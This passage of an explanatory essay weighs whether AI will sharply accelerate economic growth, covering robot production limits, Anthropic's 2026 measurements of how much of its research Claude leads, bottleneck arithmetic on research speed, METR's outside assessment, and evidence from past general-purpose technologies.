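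The 2040 date is harder to defend. Jones points out that self-driving cars won a desert race in 2005 and are still spreading slowly more than twenty years later. Robots also take time to build. Replacing 80 million American workers, about half the total, would take eight years at 10 million robots a year, roughly the number of cars and trucks that American factories build. Robots that build robots could shorten this, but only after people had built the first large batch. Growth of 30 percent by 2040 would require human-level robots around 2030 and then a much faster industrial build-up than any country has managed. Growth well above 2.5 percent would require far less, and on that point the critics have the stronger argument, because the slow simulation assumes that AI automates work no faster than past machines did.

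### How much AI research AI now does

The feedback would start in AI research, where the first measurements were made in 2026. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that AI was already speeding up the company's work. It also described a possible end point at which an AI system designs its own successor without help, but said that this had not happened and was not inevitable.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, presents an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that it completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude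 led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work, and did none of the work fully alone. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

The rise over six months is remarkable, but AI can lead a task without speeding it up. Suppose that 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before. Research would then move 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, because the remaining work would limit it, just as weak links limit an economy. For research to move ten times as fast, the part that still depends on people would have to shrink to a tenth of the original work.

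Anthropic's view of its own speed is consistent with this arithmetic. In its August risk report, summarized in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that it was moving twice as fast. Claude was by then writing a large majority of the company's new code, so writing code was evidently not the main limit on research.

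Deciding what to try next may be a tighter limit, and AI is improving at that too. The Next Web describes an experiment in which Claude and human researchers each chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. These were single decisions within projects that people had chosen, so the experiment didn't test how well Claude would choose a project.

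Anthropic's numbers come from its own records, so outsiders can't easily verify them. The fullest outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic gave METR extensive access, but then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

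Even a large speedup at AI companies would only start the loop. Their research is a small part of all research, and medical trials, field tests and new factories will take time however quickly AI improves. But AI that improves twice as fast also reaches those other fields sooner. People who expect an ordinary technology and people who expect an explosion mostly agree that the outcome depends on this. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference, defends the view that AI will affect the world as past technologies did "unless and until" a break occurs, such as AI improving itself.

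### What a handful of technologies can prove

Since 1870 perhaps five general-purpose technologies have spread through the US economy, and none caused a lasting break in the growth of income per person. By the usual statistical standard, five cases are too few to rule out that such technologies break the trend almost half the time. If each had independently had a 45 percent chance of causing a break, there would still have been a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none. The five also overlapped and depended on one another, so they provide less evidence than five independent cases would.

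The answer also depends on where the list of technologies starts. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of 16 general-purpose technologies that begins with the domestication of plants and includes steam and the factory system. Growth sped up permanently in the century when steam and factories spread. Counting from 1750 therefore gives at least one possible break in the trend, although nobody can separate the effect of steam from everything else that changed.

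The way past inventions affected research is better evidence about AI than the number of past episodes. Many earlier inventions helped with research, and Baily and colleagues list the mainframe, the personal computer and machine learning among them. Computers took over nearly all the calculation in science and engineering, yet the growth rate did not rise, and the number of researchers needed to keep chips improving at the usual pace went up 18-fold. This is a strong reason to doubt that a tool which does part of a researcher's job will change long-run growth, even if it does that part almost for free.

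Past episodes are much weaker evidence about a machine that does a whole job than about one that does only some of the steps. People did the remaining steps in every earlier case, and in Jones and Tonetti's model those steps keep growth from exploding. Jones makes a similar distinction in the working-paper version of his essay, arguing that automating intelligence itself may have broader effects than electricity or semiconductors did. No technology has yet replaced human researchers in any large field, so economists have no past growth rate from which to predict what would happen if one did.
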